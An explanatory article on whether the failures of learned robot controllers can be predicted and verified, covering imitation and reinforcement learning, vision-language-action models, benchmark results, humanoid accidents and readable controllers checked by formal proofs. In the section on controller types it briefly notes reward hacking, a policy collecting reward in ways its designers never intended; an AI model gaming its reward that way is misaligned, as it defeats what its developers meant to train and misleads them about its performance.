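# Learned robot controllers: can their failures be predicted and their trustworthiness verified?

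## What is a learned robot controller, and what does it mean to predict its failures?

A robot controller is the software that turns a robot's sensor readings into movement. For decades engineers wrote controllers by hand, as equations and rules that another engineer could read and check. A learned controller, which roboticists usually call a policy, is a neural network. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, a few thousand to several billion of them, until the network's outputs resemble recorded human demonstrations or score well in repeated trial and error. The robot may then reliably close its gripper when a mug's handle is between its fingers, but nobody wrote that rule or can find it simply by reading the network's numbers.

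Learning has enabled robots to do tasks that were hard to program with hand-written rules. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation, mentions folding clothes, making coffee and assembling objects. He judges that today's most capable policies cover only a small fraction of what general use would require and are far less reliable than humans. Most working robots are still single-purpose industrial machines, according to Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, but newer kinds are spreading. They cite a projection that around 82,000 humanoid robots will ship in 2026, up from some 2,500 in 2024. They argue that people can only use a robot if they can predict its behaviour, and note that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day.

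### The closed loop

A robot arm might be instructed to move a mug from a table to a shelf. A camera photographs the table, and sensors in the joints measure how the arm is bent. Together these readings form an observation. The policy maps the observation to an action, such as moving the gripper two centimetres forward and one down, and the motors carry it out. This moves the gripper and may shift the mug. The camera and sensors then provide a new observation, from which the policy computes the next action. The cycle repeats until the mug is on the shelf, the time limit passes or somebody stops the arm. Roboticists call this cycle a closed loop and one complete attempt a rollout.

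Because a robot controller acts in a loop, its errors change what it sees next, unlike the errors of a program that labels photographs. If the gripper stops a centimetre short and tips the mug, the next image shows a tipped mug, which the training demonstrations may not include. The policy's output for that image may be worse still, so errors can compound over a rollout. Feedback can also correct errors, since each new image gives the policy another chance to reach for the mug. It is hard to tell from an error alone whether it will get worse or be corrected.

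Many recent policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of *h* future actions, instead of one action at a time. The robot executes the first *k* actions, and then the policy computes a new chunk from a new observation. For example, if *h* = 16, *k* = 8 and the robot executes ten actions a second, the arm moves for 0.8 seconds based on a single observation. If somebody nudges a mug during that time, the policy can't adjust until it computes the next chunk.

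### Three kinds of controller

Walking and flying robots often run on small networks whose inputs are measured states such as joint angles, body tilt and speed, often a few dozen numbers. Reinforcement learning produces most of these networks. The network starts by moving a simulated robot more or less at random. A formula called the reward scores each attempt, perhaps giving points for forward speed and a penalty for falling, and the algorithm shifts the network towards whatever scored well. This formula is the main vulnerability, because a network can collect points in ways its designers never intended. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists this "reward hacking" among the reasons learned policies can be unsafe.

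Robots that handle objects usually need cameras, because most objects don't carry position sensors. Camera-based policies mostly come from imitation learning. A person steers the arm through the task many times, and the algorithm fits the network to reproduce the recorded action for each recorded image. Many of these policies are generative, meaning they sample each action from a learned distribution. If some demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the policy may represent both routes. Agia points out that a policy whose successive action distributions conflict in this way can drive the robot into its surroundings.

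Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, are much larger. Developers take a network already trained on images and text from the internet and train it further on robot demonstrations, so that it takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs motions. Researchers often study OpenVLA, which is openly released, and π0.5 (pi-0.5), from the company Physical Intelligence. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, explain that OpenVLA's visual part combines features from two pretrained image models, and caution that such features may capture a mug's handle without identifying a workable grasp. General-purpose AI models have also been tested as robot policies. *Inspect Robots* (2026) cites two September 2026 evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

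Much of the evidence on camera-based policies and VLAs comes from LIBERO, a simulation benchmark in which a virtual arm carries out written instructions with household objects. Software checks whether the objects end up where they should, so researchers can run thousands of rollouts cheaply and without breaking anything.

### Failures, failure modes and distribution shift

A rollout fails when it ends without the result that the task demands, but that result can be hard to define. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a robot must find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. The robot may make every washing motion correctly and still leave the cup dirty, so cleanliness needs its own observable test. A rollout can also complete its task but break a safety requirement, for example if the robot puts a mug on the shelf but knocks a glass to the floor with its elbow. Studies of VLAs mostly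 count completed tasks, whereas proofs mostly concern requirements such as never entering a forbidden zone, so two results about "failure" may refer to different kinds of events.

A failure mode is a recurring way of failing, and a full description of one includes both the conditions that trigger it and what the robot then does. There is decent evidence that such patterns exist. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) compared policies on one type of robot arm and found systematic patterns rather than random execution errors. Every policy showed repetition loops and unstable grasps, but the policies varied considerably in their ability to recover. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes robots that repeat the same useless grasp and robots that keep making large movements without making progress, and notes that different vision-language-action models tend to fail differently.

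Most of these catalogues cover the second half of the description better than the first. *Failing Forward* (2026) sorts 424 failures of a learned policy by root cause, by which it means the earliest meaningful thing that visibly went wrong. (The paper's text counts them as video segments from 150 failed episodes, but its table counts them as 424 episodes.) Failed grasps were the largest group, and in 96 cases (22.6%) the robot attempted no action. Gao and colleagues are stricter, writing that a missed grasp "records an outcome, not its cause". The robot may have had an outdated estimate of the mug's position, used a grip unsuitable for that mug, or closed its fingers too late. Someone who knows only that a policy often misses its grasps can't tell which mugs or kitchens to keep it away from.

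When a policy fails, the usual suspected cause is distribution shift, a difference between the situations it met in training and those it meets in use. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) concludes that no training pipeline will cover every situation a robot may encounter, so some shift is unavoidable. Shift can also arise during a rollout even if the surroundings stay the same, because the policy's own small errors carry the robot into positions that were absent from the demonstrations.

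A new tablecloth changes every pixel around the mug but may not affect the grasp. Agia notes that differences in what the camera records do not always lead to failure, but that a shift too slight for a person to notice may still push a policy out of the region where its training supports it. Such policies are highly sensitive to lighting, object position and even the wording of an instruction. Detecting unfamiliar images is therefore not enough to detect failures.

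### Four predictions

Predicting a robot's failures can mean identifying the conditions that will cause its policy to fail. For the mug robot, these might be glossy mugs when the sun is low. This kind of prediction is the most useful before deployment, because the owner can then draw the blinds. It is also the kind Agia is most pessimistic about. He writes that the failure modes of VLAs may be difficult or impossible for designers to anticipate.

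An insurer might care only about how often the robot will fail, which depends on the policy and the mixture of conditions it meets. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the mug robot fails in 2% of attempts in ordinary light and 60% of attempts in glare. In a kitchen where glare affects one attempt in twenty, the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60%, or 4.9%. In a sunnier kitchen, where glare affects three attempts in ten, the same policy fails 19.4% of the time. A failure rate measured in one setting therefore applies to another only if the mixture of conditions is the same. A person can also know the overall rate exactly without knowing that glare makes failure more likely.

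A nurse standing next to the robot more urgently needs to know whether this attempt is about to fail. Agia defines the problem as a function that takes the rollout's observations and actions so far and returns either "ok" or "failure" as early as possible. Such a function can work even if nobody understands why the policy fails. But it can be useless for planning, since its first warning may come when the mug is already in the air.

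A prediction can also cover what the robot will do when it fails. Agia divides failures into erratic ones, where the policy's intended actions change abruptly and the arm may hit something, and failures of progress, where the behaviour is consistent but the robot stalls or drifts away from its task. Only erratic failures need a fast response. Success rates don't show this difference. The SO-101 comparison stresses that models with similar task completion may fail and recover in substantially different ways. If two policies each fail one time in ten, most people would prefer the one that freezes to the one that moves erratically.

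### Trust and the grounds for it

Several accidents with humanoid robots made news in 2026. In March a dancing humanoid scattered tableware at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, and three members of staff had to hold it while one tried to switch it off through an app (SFist, *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts In Restaurant Was From Cupertino*, 2026). On 1 June a humanoid performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang kicked a boy in the stomach. In August 中国新闻周刊 (China News Weekly) reported that a robot's kick had knocked out four of a five-year-old girl's teeth during a show at a science museum in Xiangyang the previous November (*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人*, 2026). Humanoid makers say they know of nobody seriously hurt or killed by one of their robots, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, but that is hard to reconcile with the Xiangyang case.

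None of these reports establishes that a learned controller was the cause. The Xiangyang museum said an operator misjudged the safe distance and gave a wrong command. The AI Incident Database records that the exact cause of the Xinjiang kick has not been established, while *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026), a summary of Chinese coverage by the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports that the park's manager was controlling the robot. Haidilao attributed its incident to a guest's request to bring the robot closer to a table. Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robot Abandons Duties to Dance in California Restaurant, Video Goes Viral* cites the Daily Beast for a different explanation, that an employee pressed the "crazy dance" button by mistake. A show robot may combine remote control by a person, a stored routine and a learned network that keeps the robot upright, and the reports do not distinguish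 between them.

The accidents do show people relying on machines at very close quarters. To trust a robot is to rely on it like this, and grounds for trust are evidence that the reliance is safe. The diner who wanted the robot nearer trusted it, most likely without such evidence. A factory that keeps a well-tested arm behind a fence has evidence but withholds trust. Fluent behaviour can increase trust without adding evidence. One system in the dissertation *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) generates its actions together with predictions of their effects, which gives an observer something to check. The dissertation notes that this design does not prove that the predictions match what physically happens. An observer who is reassured by the predictions but never checks them trusts the robot more without having any more evidence that relying on it is safe.

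At least four kinds of claim, of differing strength, could give grounds for trusting a controller. The broadest is that a property holds in every case covered by a mathematical model. For example, the claim might be that a modelled robot arm never enters the zone where people put their hands, from any starting position in a given region. This guarantee covers only the model, which may not match the real robot. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways of judging robot policies, finds the strongest guarantees among rule-based and formal checks, but only where the condition under test, the estimate of the robot's state and the assumptions about motion represent the real task.

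A more modest claim is that the failure rate is below a bound, such as one failed rollout in a hundred, at a stated level of confidence and under conditions like those of the trials. The remaining failures could be of any severity. Another claim is that a monitor detects failures in time for somebody to act, which can be true even if the policy fails on half its attempts.

The claim may instead be that failures are contained, meaning that the arm cannot press hard enough to injure someone or reach beyond its cage, whatever the policy outputs. Containment is harder for a two-legged robot because switching it off is dangerous. A humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you", the safety engineer Michele Silva told the Wall Street Journal. An international standard on the problem is not due until mid-2028.

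Three lines of research try to produce such evidence. In interpretability, researchers examine a network's structure or its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) to find out what its behaviour depends on, which mainly helps with predicting the conditions under which it will fail. In formal verification, they try to prove that a model of the controller and its surroundings satisfies a specification, a precise statement of what the robot must always or never do. In testing, they run the controller on a limited number of cases and record what happens. One form of testing, falsification, is a deliberate search for a case that violates the specification. Manganaris and colleagues rate it effective at finding bugs but class it among the methods with weaker guarantees, since a search can miss violations that exist.

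## Do a controller's design and training tell in advance how it will fail?

A buyer can find out without any testing whether a policy learned by imitating people or by trial and error, how many demonstrations it was trained on, and in what form it outputs its actions. Theorists have derived predictions about failure from such facts. Since 2025, researchers have been able to check some of these predictions using benchmarks that alter familiar tasks.

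### How small errors add up

Compounding errors are a particular problem for imitation learning, because skilled demonstrators seldom make mistakes and so rarely show how to correct one. Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010, and the standard argument limits how many steps the robot can be expected to get wrong in a task of *T* steps. Suppose that while the robot is in situations like those in the demonstrations, the policy picks a wrong action with probability *e* at each step. The chance that its first mistake comes at any particular step is therefore at most *e*. After that mistake the robot may be somewhere unfamiliar, where the policy could get every remaining step wrong, making at most *T* wrong steps in total. The first mistake could come at any of *T* steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most *T* × *e* × *T*, or *eT*².

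If the policy has learned to get back on course within a few steps of a mistake, and *B* is that number of steps, the bound is *eTB*, which grows in proportion to *T*. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an inequality that covers both cases. The extra cost is at most *B* times the sum of the per-step error probabilities, where *B* here is the largest possible cost of the rest of the task. Setting *B* equal to *T* gives the squared bound.

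With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 500, which is 50 seconds at ten actions a second, the bound without recovery is 250 lost steps out of 500. With recovery it is 0.5 × *B*, or five lost steps if recovery takes ten. Both bounds are upper limits, and the average loss can be well below them. If mistakes are independent and every one is fatal, the policy loses about 107 steps on average, because about 61% of rollouts (0.999^500) contain no mistake and a late mistake leaves few steps to lose.

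Doubling the length of a task quadruples the bound if the policy can't recover, so long tasks should fail disproportionately often. Results on the LIBERO benchmark, which has four suites of ten tasks each (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), show some sign of this. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that π0.5, X-VLA, SmolVLA and OpenVLA-OFT (a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions) all had their lowest success rate on the Long suite. The gap between Long and the next-worst suite ranged from about 1 to 24 percentage points. Long tasks also contain more separate things to get wrong, so these figures don't confirm the squared growth.

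One possible remedy, then, is to give the policy examples of recovery. In a method called DAgger, the learned policy controls the robot and an expert supplies the correct action for the situations the robot gets into. Reinforcement learning already exposes a policy to its own mistakes during training, so the squared bound is mainly a concern for imitation learning.

### Continuous actions and action chunks

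The argument depends on each action being either right or wrong, as a chess move can be, but motor commands vary continuously. If the demonstrator moved the gripper 2 cm, the policy might output 2.01 cm, and it will practically never match the demonstrator exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which a learner's average error shrinks towards zero as it gets more data, while its chance of an inexact output stays at 100%. In that case *e* is 1 and the bound is useless. The outcome depends instead on whether a small deviation shrinks or grows over time.

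Control engineers call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance die away, as a hanging lamp stops swinging some time after somebody taps it. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version of this definition: if two copies of a robot start a distance *d* apart and receive the same commands, then after *t* steps they are at most *C* × *ρ*ᵗ × *d* apart, where *C* is a constant and *ρ* is less than 1.

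They prove that imitation can be unsafe even in such a system. They construct a family of tasks in which the robot is stable both without any steering and when the expert steers it. Every smooth, deterministic imitator does badly on at least one of these tasks. Its error in use exceeds the error achievable on the demonstrations by a factor that grows like 1.05 to the power *T*, doubling about every 14 steps until it reaches a ceiling.

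The proof involves two robots that respond differently to commands. Each has an expert that stabilises it but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations contain too little information to tell the robots apart. Any imitator that copies the expert therefore destabilises one of them. In a simulation of such a task, ordinary imitation drifted badly. Executing actions in chunks of four or eight reduced the drift, but sending no commands still ended up better than every learned policy.

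These tasks are deliberately awkward. They show that a low error on the demonstrations can't guarantee good behaviour, but a task like putting a mug on a shelf may not be awkward in the same way.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why chunks help. A slightly wrong policy that reacts at every step can keep feeding its errors back into the motion. If the robot instead carries out a whole chunk of actions before reacting again, and is stable while doing so, the deviation has time to fade. They prove that with long enough chunks, the total squared error in use is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task lasts.

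Fairly short chunks can provide this protection, but only if the robot executes them. A policy that predicts 16 actions and executes only the first doesn't get it. On a simulated tool-hanging task, policies trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded far more often when they executed slightly longer chunks.

The guarantee requires a robot that is stable without the policy's corrections. An arm usually meets this condition if the policy outputs target positions and a fast conventional controller drives the arm to them. For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from the expert's ordinary demonstrations will, in the worst case, have errors that grow exponentially. Changing the demonstrations can help. Zhang and colleagues add random jolts to the expert's movements in some demonstrations but record the expert's intended action, so the data include recoveries.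 This substantially improved imitation on a simulated running robot and worked reliably on a simulated humanoid.

An arm that executes position commands in chunks should therefore rarely drift exponentially off course, but it will react late if somebody nudges the mug. A robot that has to balance and was trained only on clean demonstrations is more likely to amplify its own errors until it falls. These predictions cover how a failure unfolds, but not which mugs or kitchens will cause it.

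How a policy encodes its actions may also affect how easily it fails. OpenVLA represents each action as seven numbers, each chosen from 256 allowed values, whereas π0.5 outputs short sequences of actions with continuous values. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations at one layer of each policy with a slightly inaccurate copy. OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO fell from 68% to between 0% and 35%, depending on the layer, while π0.5's stayed above 95%.

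When OpenVLA failed, it typically output almost no movement. The camera image then barely changed, so the policy repeated that output and the robot stayed stuck. Jin and colleagues attribute this to small errors that make the policy choose a different allowed action value and then compound. The disturbance was artificial and the two models differ in many ways besides their encoding, so this only suggests that discrete actions make a policy prone to stalling.

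### Memorised movements

A diffusion policy is a generative policy that starts from random numbers and removes noise in steps, guided by the current camera images, until a sequence of actions is left. Developers typically train one on 50 to 200 demonstrations, although the network has over 100 million adjustable numbers. They keep training until the error is low on the training data but high on data held back for checking. These policies work well despite such overfitting, which is a sign of a bad model in most of machine learning.

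In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose that diffusion policies work because they memorise their training data. On this account, the policy behaves like a lookup table. It finds the training image whose internal representation in the network is most similar to that of the current image, and outputs the action sequence that went with it. The policy repeats this lookup for each new image, so the robot can react to change even though it never generates a new action sequence.

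To test this, they recorded 30 demonstrations of an arm grasping a cup, one at each of 30 evenly spaced positions on a grid with an empty square in the middle. They then placed the cup between trained positions, moved it slowly across the empty square, moved it out of the fixed camera's view, and added distractions. The distractions included a hammer, altered shadows, and pictures of a cat and a dog in place of the fixed camera's image.

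They scored each resulting movement's similarity to the demonstrations as 1 − *d*/*D*, where *d* is the distance from the robot's movement to the nearest demonstrated one, and *D* is the distance from that demonstration to the next-nearest. If two demonstrated paths run 10 cm apart, a path halfway between them scores 0.5, and a path half a centimetre from one of them scores 0.95. A policy that blended its demonstrations to suit a new cup position should often score around 0.5.

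The scores were close to 1 both at trained positions and between them, where the policy closely followed one of the four neighbouring demonstrations. Given a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy still output a movement from its training data, and it tended to output the same one or two movements for unfamiliar images in general. The score measures copying, not success, and He and colleagues do not claim that the copied movement was the right one. In five of seven altered scenes with the cup left at a trained position, the policy matched the correct demonstration.

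They also built an actual lookup table, which stores the demonstrations and retrieves the closest match. Like the diffusion policy, it completed the grasp at all the trained positions, but it used less than 1% as much memory and computing time. The two systems could perform alike and still work differently, so the similarity scores are the better evidence for memorisation.

If the account is right, the arm will respond to a cup in a spot where no cup stood during training by reaching smoothly for a spot where one did. Whether it still gets the cup depends on how far apart the training positions were, how much error the gripper tolerates, and whether a new image taken during the reach leads to a better match.

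The account covers small datasets, and He and colleagues say larger ones might lead to real generalisation. It also doesn't apply to every kind of policy. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, a later version of the work presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, compares three policies on the same data. The diffusion policy replayed demonstrations and was surprisingly robust to unfamiliar scenes. A policy called ACT blended demonstrations but coped poorly with unfamiliar scenes. GR00T, a VLA with extensive pretraining, blended demonstrations and coped well. However, the conference slides by He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) describe GR00T as mixing blended and memorised movements in unfamiliar situations. GR00T differs from the other two policies in both pretraining and architecture, so the comparison can't show which made the difference.

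### Learning the wrong cue

Demonstrations can also lead a policy to depend on the wrong part of what it senses. In causal confusion, the policy treats an effect of the right action as a reason to take it. A standard example is a self-driving car whose camera sees a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the training footage, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the policy may learn to brake when the light is on and give little weight to pedestrians. When that policy drives the car, it doesn't brake, because the light stays off until the car brakes. Its error on recorded footage may still be tiny, because the human driver's braking always turned on the light there.

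A shortcut is a cue that works well enough in training but isn't the one the designers intended. Grant and colleagues found a clear case by giving OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction. On LIBERO's Object suite, it still succeeded in 96% of rollouts, against 99.2% with the proper instruction. On the Goal suite, its success fell from 98.8% to 12%. The policy can work out the task from the picture alone in the Object suite, so it doesn't have to use the instruction in training, whereas in the Goal suite the picture fits more than one task.

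Somebody who studied the training scenes could have predicted this without examining the network's internals. In practice, a robot may ignore an instruction that conflicts with the usual task for that scene. For example, when asked to leave the soup where it is, the robot may put it in the basket.

### How policies score when the task changes slightly

Two benchmarks from 2025 let us compare these predictions with measurements. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) has 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, each altering one of seven things: the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise, or the layout of the objects. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 97.1% on the original tasks, according to Grant and colleagues, and 69.6% on the altered ones. OpenVLA's success rate on the altered tasks was 15.6%.

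| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8% | 56.4% |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 31.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 74.2% |
| All variants | 15.6% | 69.6% |

OpenVLA-OFT's results partly fit the idea that the policy memorises movements. A new background or lighting leaves the correct movement unchanged, so a policy that replays a demonstration can still succeed. A different starting pose requires a different movement, and the policy succeeded less than a third of the time when the pose changed. Having few recoveries in the demonstrations could also explain this. The camera results are different because the correct movement stays the same, but the policy has to recognise the scene from a new angle.

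The language results closely match the shortcut. When *LIBERO-Plus* changed the instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of the Object variants, 80.5% of the Spatial variants and 53.2% of the Goal variants. Grant and colleagues found the same order when they removed the instruction. A policy that barely uses the instruction will look robust to rewording, so the 99.0% is not evidence that OpenVLA-OFT understands language.

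*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) varies the objects, their positions, the phrasing of the instruction, and the task itself. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes the official procedure, in which each policy attempts each of a suite's ten tasks 20 times per type of change, for a total of 200 rollouts. Grant and colleagues report that on this benchmark, OpenVLA and π0 failed every LIBERO task when the objects were moved slightly, and π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time. They found that success fell to about 0% in every suite when the instruction described a task absent from training.

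*LIBERO-PRO* concludes that scores above 90% on the original benchmark "largely reflect rote memorization". Consistent with this, Grant and colleagues describe a policy that reliably puts a can of soup in a basket but puts it on the floor when somebody moves the basket five centimetres to the left. Their experiments inside such networks suggest that the movements are tied to fixed positions. But memorisation is too simple to explain every result. OpenVLA-OFT coped with about three-quarters of the altered layouts in *LIBERO-Plus*, which would be surprising if it could only replay fixed movements, unless most of those layouts left the important objects roughly where they had been.

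### What design does and doesn't predict

Policies from 2026 score much higher on the altered tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its policy succeeds on 87.8% of *LIBERO-Plus* tasks and 98.2% of the originals, and that π0.5 succeeds on 85.7% of the altered ones. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a policy called ABot-M0 on all 10,030 variants without extra training, and its success rate fell from 96.75% on the original tasks to 80.03%. Performance no longer collapses, but the failure rate still rises nearly sevenfold for ΔWAM's policy, from 1.8% to 12.2%, and about sixfold for ABot-M0.

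Task length is a poor guide to failure once the scene changes. In the original benchmark, ABot-M0 did worst on the Long suite, scoring 92.0% compared with 97.6% on Goal. On the altered tasks, it scored 75.5% on Long and 75.4% on Goal. OpenVLA-OFT also did slightly worse on altered Goal tasks than on altered Long ones. The compounding-error argument is still valid, but in these tests the growth of small errors over many steps seems to matter less than whether the policy can handle the scene at all.

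Policies also differ in which conditions they handle worst. OpenVLA-OFT did worst when the starting pose was changed, with 31.9% success. *ΔWAM* reports 96.2% success in that condition for a policy trained on the benchmark's official demonstrations, so a policy trained by imitation can handle an unfamiliar starting pose. That policy still has difficulty with new viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects.

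The same method can help different policies withstand different changes. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) applied a method called JAM to policies built on two pretrained networks, Ovis-U1 and Wan, and ran each policy once on the same 1,506 altered tasks. With Ovis-U1, only the JAM version succeeded on 71 tasks with a changed camera or viewpoint, and only the version without JAM succeeded on 9. With Wan, the numbers were nearly equal, at 31 and 28. Wan gained most from JAM when the robot's starting state changed, the one condition where Ovis-U1 didn't gain. Knowing that a policy used JAM would not have been enough to predict which changes it could withstand.

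Failure rates are even harder to predict, because they depend so much on which changes are tested. In simulations of the same 40 basic tasks, OpenVLA succeeded on 28.5% of altered layouts in *LIBERO-Plus* but on none of the tasks with moved objects in *LIBERO-PRO*. *RoboSeed* cautions that a lower score on one type of change doesn't establish what caused the failures, because the types differ in difficulty.

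Design and training are a better guide to the kind of failure. A small diffusion policy is likely to replay a movement it has stored, and a policy that could infer its training tasks from images is likely to ignore instructions. The evidence comes from a handful of policies, mostly in simulation, and large pretrained policies such as GR00T may not fit any one pattern. Knowing the likely failure still helps people decide what to watch for. An arm that replays a demonstration moves smoothly even when reaching for a mug that isn't there, so someone watching for jerky or hesitant movements will miss the failure.

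## Are controllers that people can read easier to predict?

Engineers could use a controller that people can read, such as a decision tree, a short formula or a logic circuit, instead of inferring a network's failures from its training. An engineer who can see the rule that closes the gripper might also see when it will go wrong. Researchers have built readable controllers for simulated balancing, walking and running, and some have tried to prove that these controllers work.

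### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. In a tree for balancing a pole on a moving cart, the first question might be whether the pole leans right by more than two degrees. Each answer leads to another question or to an action, such as pushing the cart right.

Training a good decision tree directly by trial and error is hard. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) proposed training a neural network first and then training a tree to copy it. The paper's algorithm, VIPER, adapts DAgger, with the network as the expert that corrects the tree.

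The network first controls the simulated system for a few rollouts, while the algorithm records each state and the network's action. The algorithm then weights each state by the network's estimate of total future reward from there, minus its estimate if the worst available action is taken first. It samples states from the records in proportion to their weights and fits a tree to the sample. Next the tree controls the system, and the algorithm records each state the tree reaches with the action the network would have taken there. The cycle repeats, and at the end the algorithm keeps the best tree.

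With these weights, training fits a small tree mainly to the states where mistakes do the most harm. If a wrong push loses one point when the pole is upright and 100 points when it is about to fall, the second state will appear 100 times as often in the new dataset. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (questions and final actions) to play perfectly, whereas DAgger needed 7,967.

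### The fault in a perfect player

Bastani and colleagues also used VIPER on a toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle guards the fourth. The resulting tree had only 31 nodes and got the maximum score in testing. They then tried to prove that it could never miss the ball.

The proof requires only that any ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, because the argument then repeats indefinitely. The tree and the rules of the game were written as linear inequalities, and Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying such formulas, looked for an exception. It found one when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle then moves back and forth and may miss it.

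The original network handled this case correctly, so making the controller readable had introduced a fault. The network may have had other faults, which Bastani and colleagues could not rule out. But readability helped with the repair. By studying the exception, they found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and they corrected it by adding one question at the top of the tree. Lengthening the paddle from eight units to nine also worked. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses.

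In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, a tree with one question and two actions earned a perfect score. The proof that the pole stays up covers only the first ten time steps and uses a simplified, linear version of the physics. Bastani and colleagues also checked another pair of controllers, a network and its tree, for stability, meaning that the pole settles at its target. Both had perfect scores, but neither was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. To get a tree that passed the stability check, they had to copy a conventional controller designed for stability, and even that tree passed only for starting states very close to the target.

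### A one-line formula that fails for ever

A formula can be even shorter than a tree. In 2023 Cyranka, Church and Lessard, in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, examined a published formula for swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there:

torque = −7.08 sin *θ* − (13.39 sin *θ* + 3.12 *ω*) / cos *θ* + 0.27

Here *θ* is the pendulum's angle from upright and *ω* is how fast it is turning. The score adds up penalties, mostly for being away from upright, so zero is perfect. Over 100 rollouts the formula averaged −150 and a deep network averaged −149.

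A simulator computes the physics in small time steps, and programmers can choose between several standard rules for each step. When Cyranka and colleagues changed the rule, the formula's average fell to −703, while the network's was −138. From some starting states, the pendulum never settled under the formula and kept repeating the same swing. They used computer arithmetic that tracks rounding errors to prove that these cycles exist. The cycles also occur under the original rule with time steps as short as a thousandth of a second, so a coarse simulation can't be the whole explanation.

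Bad starting states exist in the original simulator too, but an average over random starts can miss them. Cyranka and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the starts with the largest penalties. The worst 1,000-step runs they found scored −874 for the published formula and −426 for the network. They also proved that a formula of their own has an endless cycle in the simulator used to train it, though its average of −207 was already worse than the network's.

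Readers can find some faults of this kind by working through the formula by hand, if they think to check the right position. The search found a run of 1,000 steps with a score of −9,869.6, or −π² per step, which is the penalty for hanging straight down without moving. In both of the short formulas that Cyranka and colleagues built for the pendulum, every term contains sin *θ* or *ω*. Since sin *θ* and *ω* are both zero when the pendulum hangs still, the motor does nothing.

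The endless cycles are much harder to see. The formula gives the torque at one instant, but where the pendulum goes next also depends on gravity, its speed and the motor's limits. To foresee a cycle, a reader would have to pick the right starting state and then work through the formula and the physics repeatedly. The average fell from −150 to −703 without any change to the formula. The failure arises from the controller and the physics together, so reading the controller alone can't be enough to predict it.

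Deep networks have this problem too. On a harder task, in which a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it, Cyranka and colleagues proved that their deep network has endless cycles, although small ones. In one of the formula's bad runs, the pole stayed almost upright while the cart accelerated away.

They conclude that controllers with more parameters are more robust. The pendulum results fit this, but the swing-up results are mixed. In two of the four simulator settings, the worst run they found for a network of 25 neurons was far worse than the formula's.

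### What readability costs

Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, train controllers that are logic circuits. The circuit compares each sensor reading with 63 thresholds and records each result as a one or a zero. Small lookup tables each take six of these bits and output one bit, and a second layer of tables does the same with their outputs. The circuit then counts the ones in each group of final outputs and converts each count into a motor command. Training sets the contents of the tables and the connections between them.

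These results show how readable controllers scored against neural networks:

| Task | Readable controller | Its score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Tree, 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Atari Pong | Tree, 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Pendulum | One-line formula | −150 | −149 |
| Pole swing-up | Longer formula | 334 | 383 |
| Half-cheetah (two-legged runner) | Tree, 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |
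| Half-cheetah | Circuit, about 2,000 tables | 7,500 | 11,500 |
| Humanoid | Circuit, about 2,000 tables | 6,100 | 6,200 |

(The two half-cheetah rows come from different studies with different training methods, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful.)

Circuits also matched networks on three other simulated walking and hopping tasks. The half-cheetah circuit learned to run, but more slowly, and Kresse and Lampert raised its score above 10,300 by using 16,384 tables in each layer.

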